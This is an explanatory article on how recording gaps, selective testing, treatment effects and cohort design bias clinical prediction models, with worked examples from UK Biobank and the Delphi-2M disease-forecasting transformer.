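In UK Biobank, poorer and non-white participants with unrecorded anaemia were more likely to have it recorded later. Within five years, 36% of the most deprived fifth had a record, compared with 25% of the least deprived fifth, and 44% of non-white participants had one, compared with 30% of white participants. Adjusting for how low the haemoglobin was made almost no difference. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle cell disease are more common in non-white people and count as anaemia in the records, but excluding their codes only reduced the gap by ethnicity from 14 to 11 percentage points. The reasons for the gaps can't be determined from these data, but more contact with doctors may be part of the reason, because people who had had a haemoglobin test in the previous year were also more likely to have their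 anaemia recorded.

For diabetes, after training on blood values, the model selected 89% of the undiagnosed non-white participants who had diabetes-range values, up from 32%. The share for white participants did not change, so all of the model's advantage for diabetes came from non-white participants. But it achieved this by selecting 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, up from 26%. Only about 3% of those selected had a value in the diabetic range, which is little better than the 2.6% that testing every undiagnosed non-white participant would have found.

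Even that 2.6% may be too high. HbA1c tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so some of these participants may have crossed the threshold at a blood sugar level that would leave a white person below it. Laboratory measurements avoid bias from doctors' habits, but they can still be biased.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Developers without such measurements can try to correct the labels. One family of methods, positive-unlabelled learning, treats people with a recorded diagnosis as cases and everyone else as unknown instead of healthy. The simplest version assumes that the recording rate is the same for all cases, so that the recorded cases are a random sample of all cases. The developer then divides every predicted risk by that rate, which leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. In the example of groups A and B,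 the average rate is 70%, and dividing by it gives risks of 26% and 14% where both should be 20%.

If the developer knows the recording rate *c* for each kind of patient, and *g* is the risk that the model learned from the records, then

P(disease | no diagnosis, X) = *g*(1 − *c*) / [*c*(1 − *g*)].

For group A this is (0.18 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.82), or 2.4%, and for group B it is (0.10 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.90), or 11%. These values match the table at the start of the section, and group B now comes first for testing.

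Jeong's group tried this correction, using the enrolment blood results to estimate *c*. With logistic regression on 115 inputs, the number of cases found per 1,000 tested rose from 15.6 to 18.2 for diabetes, from 14.3 to 16.9 for kidney disease and from 56.8 to 74.1 for anaemia. For kidney disease and anaemia, this was about as good as training directly on the blood values, but for diabetes the figure with direct training was 20.5. With boosting, the correction brought no clear gain for diabetes and still did worse than direct training for anaemia. The formula is sound, then, but in this test it needed measurements that developers usually lack. Methods that don't use them have to assume something about how doctors choose whom to test.

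### Assuming that the record explains testing

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a method that alternates between two steps until the predictions settle. The first step replaces the "healthy" label of each untested patient with the model's current estimate of that patient's risk. The second retrains the model on these estimates and the real test results, with a penalty that lowers an untested patient's estimated risk more if similar patients are usually tested. This penalty offsets the advantage that heavily tested groups have in the labels.

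The method requires accurate tests, and every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested. It also assumes that a patient's group can affect testing but has no effect on disease once the inputs are known. The most doubtful assumption is that tested and untested patients with the same recorded inputs have the same risk. Doctors order tests partly because of things they see but don't record, as the example of the 4 am blood tests showed.

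In one simulation, a quarter of people were tested, and the group with half as much disease was twice as likely to be tested. The new method's median AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested people as healthy. A model trained only on tested people did better, at 0.815, but was less dependable across different versions of the simulated disease. Its lowest AUROC was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method.

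Chang and Wiens also used 5,301 real hospital patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture, and hid some sepsis labels according to invented testing rules. Their model reached a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained with every label. Because they built the testing rules from recorded data, the experiment couldn't test what happens when doctors act on unrecorded signs.

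### Assuming a known disease rate

*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) models each person's risk as having a recorded part and an unrecorded part, such as how much pain the doctor notices. The chance of a test rises with the total risk and can also depend on other factors, such as screening policy. This is more realistic, but the data then provide very little information about the risk of untested people, who could all be ill or all be healthy.

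Two constraints narrow this down. The prevalence constraint sets the average risk in the whole population to a figure from outside the data. The expertise constraint assumes that certain features affect testing only through disease risk. The researchers suggest height as an example, since a doctor ordering a cancer test would consider it only because of its link to risk.

They applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 women in UK Biobank aged 45 or under at enrolment. In the following ten years 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women. Without that constraint, the model learned that breast cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts earlier research. The NHS doesn't invite women for screening before 50, so the younger women who had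 mammograms were unusually likely to have the disease. With the constraint, the age trend became plausible.

Predicted risk is harder to check in untested women, but some of them came back for a later visit. Among these women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk developed breast cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. The AUROC was 0.63, similar to that of established breast cancer risk scores that use comparable inputs.

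The outside cancer rate is the weak point because it comes from national statistics, which leave out undetected cancers, and the rate among UK Biobank's volunteers differs from the national one. Balachandar and colleagues note that their model can also work with an approximate rate, which helps if the developer has a fair idea of how wrong the rate might be.

### Assuming that the disease only gets worse

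A third approach uses the stage at which doctors find a disease. If one group's diagnoses come mostly at a late stage, doctors have probably been testing that group too little at the early stage. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves between states nobody observes directly. In each time period a person has no disease, early disease or late disease, and can only stay in that state or get worse. If the person is tested, the result reveals their state. From the pattern of tests and results, the model estimates how often each group gets tested and how likely each undiagnosed person is to be ill. The researchers then fill in the diagnoses that people would probably have received at the testing rate of a well-monitored group,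 and train an ordinary prediction model on the completed data.

Besides one-way progression, the method assumes that the tests make no mistakes, that early disease turns into late disease at the same rate in everyone, and that testing depends only on the current stage and a list of recorded characteristics. In simulations that met these conditions, the undertested group had 1.34 times as many cases as an uncorrected model predicted, and about as many as the corrected model predicted. When the test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the group had 1.20 times as many cases as the corrected model predicted, so most of the error remained. When disease progressed faster in the undertested group than in the other group, the ratio was 0.90, so the corrected model overestimated the undertested group's risk.

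They also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants, and the ratio of observed to predicted cases improved from 1.55 to 1.01. However, the observed cases include the diagnoses that the hidden Markov model had filled in, so the improvement shows that the final model agrees with the correction, but not whether the correction is right. A comparison with the blood results from enrolment would be a more independent test.

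The estimated odds of a urine test for kidney damage in any six months were ten times as high for people with diabetes as for others, and about 30% lower for women than for men. They were 49% higher for non-white participants and 11% higher for the most deprived fifth. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest that these groups may have had other illnesses that the model left out. These findings, the anaemia results and the lower testing rates for Black patients in Boston together show that a developer can't assume in advance which group's disease is missing from the records.

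### Measuring a sample

Jeong and colleagues also tested two ways of using blood results from a random 10% of the training participants, about 14,000 people. Training directly on the results found 16.8 cases of diabetes, 14.2 of kidney disease and 66.1 of anaemia per 1,000 people tested. Using them instead to estimate the recording rate and correct the labels found 16.4, 15.2 and 61.6. The two approaches differed clearly only for anaemia, where direct training was better.

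Compared with the uncorrected model trained on diagnoses, using the sample substantially improved results for anaemia but brought little or no improvement for diabetes and kidney disease, probably because there were fewer cases. A tenth of the training data contains around 375 people with unrecorded anaemia, but only about 100 with unrecorded diabetes and 50 with unrecorded kidney disease. A sample this small may therefore be more useful for testing models than for training them, since developers could compare models on the disease itself rather than on later diagnoses.

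## Treatment that changes the outcome being predicted

Hospitals record deaths almost perfectly, but whether a patient dies depends on the treatment as well as the disease. The risk a model learns is therefore, as noted earlier, an average weighted by how often doctors gave each treatment. Leaving selection and recording errors aside, it is

P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = *a*) × P(A = *a* | X).

Removing treatment orders from the inputs, as a developer might after seeing Epic's sepsis results, doesn't help here, because the treatment still affected who died. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) treat this as a causal problem separate from leakage. They advise developers to state that such a model predicts outcomes under the care that patients in the data received.

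### Risk under the usual care

In an invented example, an infection kills 30% of patients who also have kidney disease if they are treated on an ordinary ward, and 10% if they are treated in intensive care. For patients who also have heart disease, the figures are 15% and 5%. Doctors send 90% of the kidney patients to intensive care and none of the heart patients. The death rate is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12% for kidney patients and 15% for heart patients. A model trained on these records ranks the heart patients as the higher-risk group, although kidney patients are twice as likely as heart patients to die without intensive care.

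Another hospital has 1,000 patients of each kind but only 1,000 intensive care places, which it gives to the patients with the highest predicted risk.

| Who gets intensive care | Deaths, kidney patients | Deaths, heart patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of kidney patients, as in the training data | 120 | 150 | 270 |
| All heart patients, as the model suggests | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| All kidney patients | 100 | 150 | 250 |

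The model's risks were correct for the care in its training data, but following them leads to 80 more deaths than the old practice.

Data from other hospitals would give different risks for the same disease. In a hospital that sends half of its kidney patients to intensive care, 20% of all kidney patients die, compared with 28% in a hospital that sends a tenth.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one method, which produced readable if-then rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care.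 That care reduced their death rate to below the average for pneumonia patients. A hospital following the rule would have treated patients with asthma at home.

Asthma patients also tend to seek care sooner, according to lecture slides by Caruana (2017). The advantage this gives them might persist under a new admission policy, but the advantage from intensive care would not.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A neural network spreads what it learns over many weights, so the researchers couldn't see what the networks had learned about asthma. They assumed it was the same pattern that appeared in the rules. They could have repaired that pattern, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose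 logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem. Asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that predicted a low risk for them scored better.

Two decades later, Caruana's group returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They trained a model that gives each of the 46 inputs its own risk curve, which a doctor can inspect as a graph, and adds up the curves along with terms for ten pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The group suspects that patients with these other two conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care.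 The rule-based system had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody had noticed that pattern in the 1990s. In the abstract for a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says his group believes the neural network had learned it as well.

An expert can set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but needs evidence from outside the data to know how high the curve should be. If a developer deletes asthma and retrains the model, the model may learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. The method also depends on someone noticing that a curve looks wrong. If treatment had only halved the extra risk from asthma, the curve would still have shown asthma raising the risk, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

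Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under the usual care, but not for treatment decisions.

### Harmful models that stay accurate

A hospital that followed the infection model could discover its mistake by monitoring, because 30% of its kidney patients would die instead of the predicted 12%, and the AUROC would fall from 0.53 to 0.28. But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can cause harm while its AUROC rises. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse after doctors start using it, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises.

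Their example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. Because it has side effects, a hospital reserves it for patients likely to live longest, and uses a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These are invented figures for 1,000 patients of each kind:

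| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Another 200 patients die within six months, and the model ranks patients better than before because those it predicted would die sooner now do so more often.

The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. Once they use the model, doctors treat only the patients on one side of a cut-off. Only one group's treatment changes, so a rise in AUROC means that the two groups' outcomes have moved apart. Knowing the earlier practice is then enough to work out whether the change did harm.

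| Earlier practice | New rule | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat nobody | Treat those likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

If the treatment helps every patient, reserving it for those likely to do well always makes the model self-fulfilling, however accurate it was at first. If doctors previously treated everyone, this policy harms the patients who no longer get the treatment. When doctors start treating previously untreated high-risk patients, the AUROC rises only if the treatment harms them. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam's group found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The group used no patient data, and the table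 does not cover hospitals where doctors already treated only some patients, which is the usual situation.

Checking calibration would have exposed the radiotherapy model's error, since it predicted 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated only if treatment did not change, or changed only for kinds of patient whose outcome it did not affect. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for decisions. This goes too far, because treatment affects more than the predicted outcome. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects.

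A loss of calibration doesn't show whether patients have benefited or been harmed. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example of each. In one, a model warns that patients with sepsis will develop low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and steroids in time to prevent it, and the model then seems to overestimate risk. In the other, a hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient is denied ECMO and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO then improves, the hospital's data will never show it for these patients.

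One response is to compare predictions with the outcome patients would have had without treatment, which *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) calls counterfactual calibration. Researchers have to estimate that outcome for treated patients because they can't observe it. For retraining, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. A hospital can do this only if it knows which decisions the model affected. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that knowing a doctor used the model is not enough, because doctors may modify its recommendation or be unable to carry out the intended treatment.

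### Decisions to stop life support

In intensive care, a decision to stop treatment can directly cause the death that a model learns to predict. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but nobody will find out if the prognosis was wrong. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), which predicts deaths in neurological intensive care, warns that a model trained on such deaths may learn past decisions to limit treatment as well as the patients' biological risk.

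Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with the same recorded inputs would survive on continued life support, and doctors can't tell which ones. A hospital that withdraws support from 30 of them will have 14 survivors, and one that withdraws it from 80 will have 4. A model trained at the second hospital predicts 4% survival. If this prediction leads doctors at the first hospital to withdraw support more often, the hospital's survival rate will fall towards 4%.

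Decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment depend on more than the illness. *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2024) studied intensive care units in Singapore and adjusted for severity of illness, among other factors. The odds that doctors withheld treatment were 1.9 times as high for patients who depended completely on others for daily activities as for independent patients. Doctors were also more likely to withdraw treatment from patients whose hospital bills the government subsidised more. The odds of withholding treatment were 35% lower for Malay than for Chinese patients, and 59% higher for Muslims than for people with no religion. Almost all Malay Singaporeans are Muslim, so their combined odds are about the same as those of a Chinese patient with no religion (0.65 × 1.59 ≈ 1.03). Some of these differences may reflect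 what patients and families wanted, which a model trained on deaths can't separate from the prognosis.

A poor prognosis can be correct even when it influences treatment. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (2021) covers patients at a hospital that combined several kinds of test and usually waited at least seven days before deciding. Some patients stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis, and none made an unexpected late recovery. This offers some reassurance about the hospital's procedure, though these patients may have differed from those whose support ended. They left hospital alive, in a coma or in unresponsive wakefulness, so a model of hospital deaths would count them as survivors. It would count similar patients whose support ended as deaths, and would therefore still learn to predict the decision to end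 support.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A doctor choosing between treatments needs P(Yᵃ | X), where Yᵃ is the outcome a patient with characteristics X would have under treatment *a*. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. Adding treatment as an input to an ordinary model doesn't provide this probability, because the model then compares patients whom doctors chose to treat with those they didn't.

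Unmeasured confounding occurs when something missing from the data affects both the treatment and the outcome. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with identical recorded inputs, half are frail in a way that doctors notice but don't record. Treatment halves the risk of death, from 40% to 20% in frail patients and from 10% to 5% in the others. Doctors treat 400 of the frail patients and 100 of the others. Of the 500 treated patients, 85 die (17%), and of the 500 untreated patients, 80 die (16%), so the treatment appears slightly harmful even though it halves the risk of death in both groups.

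The same reversal appears in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which models ten-year cardiovascular risk using the records of 4 million British patients. For an example patient, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140, an ordinary model predicted a risk of 17.7% with blood pressure drugs and 15.3% without them. When the researchers fixed the effect of the drugs at a value from earlier research and estimated the rest of the model from the data, her predicted risk became 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without them.

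This model underestimates Jane's risk if she returns after three months on the drugs with a blood pressure of 120. Her predicted risk on treatment drops to 11.1%, because the model counts the benefit of the drugs twice, once through the treatment and again through the lower blood pressure. Sperrin and colleagues solved this by using her pre-treatment blood pressure at every visit, which gives 13.0% both times.

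One model can compare several options by making an ordinary prediction at the first visit and then applying causal effects from published research to any later change in blood pressure, cholesterol or weight.

| Jane's options at her first visit | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.9% |
| Statins | 12.6% |
| Blood pressure drugs, if they lower it to 120 | 10.7% |
| All three risk factors at healthy levels | 6.2% |

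On average, this model's predictions were within about 0.1 percentage points of the outcomes used to test it. But Sperrin's group constructed those outcomes by applying the same assumed treatment effects to the patients' records, so the test can't show whether the effects are right. They also tried a more independent check, which follows only patients who stay on a given treatment and weights them to represent everyone. The model appeared miscalibrated on this check, but a few patients had enormous weights, and the method reversed the estimated treatment effects, which suggests unmeasured confounding. Confidence in the predictions for Jane therefore depends mainly on confidence in the outside research.

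Large weights arise when few patients go without a treatment. If doctors treat 99% of patients of some kind, each untreated patient represents 100 people. Among 1,000 such patients, only ten are untreated, and if their risk of death is 30%, the estimate depends on about three deaths. If doctors treat every patient of that kind, the data contain no direct evidence about what happens without treatment, and a model can only extrapolate from other kinds of patients. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2026) likens this to guessing.

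Correcting for treatment sometimes makes little difference. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (2026) estimated the risk that prostate cancer would spread if nobody had surgery to remove the prostate. The researchers used the g-formula, which here meant modelling the outcome from treatment and patient characteristics, then recalculating it with everyone's treatment set to no surgery. Refitting an existing risk model to this hypothetical cohort improved its performance only marginally over fitting it to the real one. The researchers expect a larger difference when treatment has a stronger link to the outcome.

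The stated policy can treat some patients and not others. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) gives the example of predicting five-year deaths if heart transplants became much harder to get than in the training data. In its simulation, about 75% of people received a treatment, and an ordinary regression no longer matched the outcomes when access fell sharply. The new method still matched them, but the researchers had given it the correct form of the model, which they would not know with real patients.

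### When ordinary risk is enough

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that prediction models are futile or harmful unless they are causal. An ordinary model predicts risk under the treatment practices in its data. They argue that such predictions are useful where practice is similar and the aim is to find people who need more help. Their example is OxMIV, which estimates the one-year risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness. A clinical team can use it to decide whom to offer closer follow-up or treatment for substance misuse. They accept that choosing between treatments requires causal methods, but warn that these methods rest on assumptions nobody can test, including the absence of unmeasured confounding.

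Their argument works best when doctors add to the usual care. A team that offers extra help to people with a high OxMIV score leaves the existing treatment in place, so risk under current care is the relevant figure. The pneumonia project, by contrast, intended to send low-risk patients home, which would have removed the care that made some of them low-risk. Even when doctors only add care, the people at highest risk are not always those who benefit most. And if the extra help works, the next model will learn from records of patients who received it.

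Many models in use still predict outcomes under observed care, according to *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of models that forecast how a patient's health will develop. A cluster-randomised trial can test separately whether using such a model helps patients, even if researchers don't know every confounder. They randomly assign whole hospitals or teams to work with or without the model, then compare patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test. Balcarcel's group agree that it isolates the model's effect, but point out that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients and their treatment may have changed.

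## Delphi-2M: several biases in one model

Delphi-2M, which forecasts a person's future diseases from past ones, shows how several biases can combine in one model. Its developers, mainly at the European Bioinformatics Institute and the German Cancer Research Center, looked for these biases and published what they found. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and its tests. Nature published the article and, later that year, an *Author Correction* (2025).

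### From diagnoses to predicted rates

Delphi-2M is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and its design is based on GPT-2, an early language model. A language model reads text as a sequence of word fragments, called tokens, and predicts the next one. In Delphi-2M a token is a diagnosis, paired with the person's age in days when it first appeared. The model predicts 1,256 diagnoses and death, and uses further tokens for sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol only as inputs.

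The model updates its predictions when a new token arrives, and a healthy young person may go decades without a diagnosis. The researchers therefore scattered artificial "no event" tokens through each history, about one every five years.

At each token the model gives a rate λ for every disease and for death. The probability that disease *j* comes next is its share of the total,

P(next event is *j*) = λⱼ / Σᵢ λᵢ,

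and the average waiting time until the next event is 1/Σᵢ λᵢ. Suppose a person's yearly rates are 0.02 for diabetes, 0.01 for a heart attack and 0.01 for death, and nothing else can happen. The total is 0.04, so the next event has a 50% chance of being diabetes, the average wait is 25 years, and the chance of any event within a year is 1 − e^(−0.04), or 3.9%. Training penalises the model for errors in both the type of the next event and its timing. As with the simpler loss described earlier, the penalty is lowest when the rates match the frequencies in the data, including any frequencies that are wrong.

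The researchers trained the model on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and held out 100,639 others. The version they analysed has 2.2 million parameters, about the best size for this amount of data. The AUROC on the held-out participants, calculated among people of the same sex and similar age, averaged about 0.76 across diseases. It fell to 0.70 when the model could use only information at least ten years old. Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as established risk scores, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single HbA1c blood test.

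The statistician Mark van de Wiel criticises these figures in *From Data to Diagnosis*, a post on the blog of VVSOR, the Dutch statistics society. He argues that the "no event" tokens are fake and greatly flatter the model's performance for healthy people. The tokens do improve the model's predictions, but the AUROC is calculated for diagnoses, so predicting an artificial token does not count towards it. He also objects that Delphi-2M gives no uncertainty for its estimates for individuals, which matters more for a patient than for a health planner who averages over thousands of people.

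### Nobody dies before enrolment

UK Biobank enrolled most of its participants between the ages of 40 and 70, but Delphi-2M is trained on their medical histories from birth. Medical records and participants' own reports supply the diagnoses from before enrolment, but the data include no deaths from that period because everyone who joined was alive. A participant who enrolled at 60 therefore contributes 60 years of data in which they could not have died.

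The effect on the estimated death rate depends on how many participants have already enrolled at a given age. If *m* is the true yearly death rate at that age and *e* is the share of participants who enrolled before it, only that share can have a recorded death, so the rate in the data is about *m* × *e*. These figures are invented, and they ignore the better health of volunteers:

| Age | True yearly death rate | Already enrolled | Death rate in the data |
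|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 30% | 0.09% |
| 60 | 0.8% | 70% | 0.56% |
| 75 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

The researchers tested calibration in five-year age bands, and the predicted rates closely matched the observed ones. This check could not reveal the missing deaths, because they are missing for the held-out participants too. Shmatko and colleagues also plotted the model's yearly mortality estimates and the cohort's death rates against national figures from the Office for National Statistics, which showed that many deaths were missing from the cohort. In *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk* (Borfitz, 2025), Tomas Fitzgerald, one of the developers, says that the model resisted "allowing anyone to die before the age of 40". Healthy volunteer bias, which continues after enrolment, lowers the death rate further.

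An individual participant's death rate is zero until the day of enrolment and then jumps to its normal level, rather than rising gradually as in the table. UK Biobank also recorded smoking, alcohol use and body mass index on that day. In the invented example, a 60-year-old with no smoking token in their history has not enrolled yet and has a death rate of 0%, while one with a "never smoked" token has a rate of 0.8%. A model trained on these histories would learn to predict a higher risk of death after the token, although the token only marks the date from which deaths could be recorded.

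To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues moved the lifestyle tokens by a random amount, between 20 years earlier and 40 years later, so that they no longer coincide with the jump. They acknowledge that this probably also weakens the real effects of smoking, alcohol and weight, since a token may now appear decades before or after the day a person reported their habits. The change does not correct for the missing deaths.

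Other UK Biobank models have a related problem with measurements taken at enrolment. *Continuous-Time Bayesian Networks with Structured Shrinkage Priors for Modelling Multimorbidity Trajectories* (2026) notes that some participants already had a disease when their biomarkers were measured, so a link between the two doesn't show that the biomarker came first.

### Cancers that killed before enrolment

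Immortality bias also lowers the recorded rates of diseases that often kill. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people develop a cancer at 50, and 60 of them die of it before UK Biobank sends its invitations ten years later. If nobody else dies and the survivors are as likely to enrol as everyone else, 40 in every 9,940 potential participants have had the cancer. The cohort's rate is then 0.4% instead of the true 1%, which gives an enrolment ratio of 0.4. The ratio would be 1 for a disease that kills nobody, such as hay fever, so the cohort also makes the cancer look rarer relative to hay fever than it is.

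The same data make the cancer look less dangerous than it is, because every participant who had it at 50 and enrolled at 60 survived for at least ten years.

The standard correction for the missing deaths, called adjustment for left truncation, counts people as at risk only from the date they enrolled. In the table, both the deaths and the person-years would then come from the 30% who had enrolled by age 50, and the estimate would return to 0.3%. *Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies* (2026) applied this adjustment to six cancers in about 250,000 women in UK Biobank. A new method that also uses diagnoses made before enrolment gave very similar results. A third method counted only patients whose later death the study had observed. Its rates were too low because many women live for a long time after a cancer diagnosis.

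A developer could make a similar adjustment to a model like Delphi-2M by leaving death out of the training penalty for the years before each person enrolled. That would correct the death rate after enrolment age, but the cohort would still contain no evidence about deaths at 30. Follow-up is also short at older ages, and Shmatko and colleagues consider the model unreliable from age 80.

### Learning where the diagnoses came from

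UK Biobank took its diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practice records, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries. Hospitals record more of the severe diseases, such as heart attacks and septicaemia (a life-threatening blood infection), while participants' own reports and general practice records hold mostly common complaints. Some sources were missing for some participants or periods, so all the diagnoses that only those sources would have recorded were missing too.

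Delphi-2M does not receive the source of each diagnosis as an input, but the kind of disease is a strong clue. An invented example shows how gaps in the records can then affect predictions. Hospital records are available for 600 of 1,000 participants, and 300 of those 600 already have a hospital diagnosis. A new disease, which only hospitals diagnose, affects 5% of all participants and is unrelated to the earlier diagnoses.

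| | People | Have the disease | Disease recorded | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier hospital diagnosis | 300 | 15 | 15 | 5% |
| No earlier hospital diagnosis | 700 | 35 | 15 | 2.1% |

The recorded rate is 2.3 times as high among people with an earlier diagnosis, because that diagnosis shows that their hospital records are available.

In Delphi-2M the difference was much larger. Shmatko and colleagues found that, for diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicted rates that were on average ten times as high for people with other hospital records as for people without them. For septicaemia, for which 93% of diagnoses came from hospitals, the predicted rate was eight times as high.

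The researchers accept that some of these links may reflect real medicine. One disease can lead to another, and a hospital that admits a patient for one problem may diagnose a second. The invented example suggests that gaps alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, because hospital records would have to be available for only one in ten of the people without a hospital diagnosis. People who have been in hospital are also sicker on average, so real illness probably accounts for part of the ratio. Shmatko and colleagues still conclude that some of the links are artefacts of how UK Biobank compiled its data, but the published figures don't show how large that share is.

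They also examined the links with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The method removes inputs in many combinations, here by replacing diagnoses with "no event" tokens, and averages the change each input makes. Suppose the predicted rate of septicaemia is 1 unit for a person with no earlier diagnoses, 4 after a heart attack, 2 after diabetes and 16 after both. The heart attack multiplies the rate by 4 if added first and by 8 if added after diabetes, which gives an average factor of 5.7 on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation gives diabetes a factor of 2.8, and the two factors multiply to 16.

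Across the 100,639 held-out participants, diseases recorded mostly by one source had more influence on the model's predictions of other diseases from that source. A SHAP value alone can't show why. The heart attack would get the same 5.7 whether it made septicaemia more likely or only showed that hospital records were available. The researchers found the source effect by grouping diseases by where their records came from, information the model never had. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) instead studies the internal state of a similar model.

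Fitzgerald told Borfitz that picking up on the data sources "actually helps the model to be better at predicting", but might limit how well it generalises. In UK Biobank, a person without available hospital records is less likely to have septicaemia recorded, so a low prediction tends to match the data. In a clinic whose records omit hospital diagnoses, the model could give the same low prediction to a patient who has just spent a month in hospital.

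Kavaklı and Tek hid the gaps in their dementia data by filling them with random values. That wouldn't work for Delphi-2M, because a missing diagnosis leaves no blank to fill and looks the same as good health. A developer would need a separate record of which sources covered each person and when, and could then exclude hospital diseases from the training penalty for periods without hospital data.

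Delphi-2M's inputs did not include ethnic background or deprivation, but its predicted rates, like the recorded diagnosis rates, were lower for white participants and rose with deprivation. Some of these differences are probably real, but testing and recording habits may also contribute.

### Why the Danish test did not expose the biases

Shmatko's group then applied the model, without retraining, to health registries covering 1.93 million people in Denmark. They compared the result with a similar test on UK Biobank participants who were still alive in July 2020. In each test, the model used records up to a cut-off date, skipped a year and predicted diagnoses in the year after that.

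| | UK Biobank test | Danish test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 471,057 | 1.93 million |
| Age range | 50–80 | 50–80 |
| Sources of diagnoses | Participants, general practices, hospitals, registries | Hospital and death registries |
| Smoking, alcohol, body mass index | Included | Not available |
| Average AUROC | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The drop is small, and diseases that were easy to predict in one country tended to be easy to predict in the other (a correlation of 0.76). This is good evidence that much of what the model learned about the order in which diseases occur holds outside Britain, but the test's design makes it weak evidence about the two biases above.

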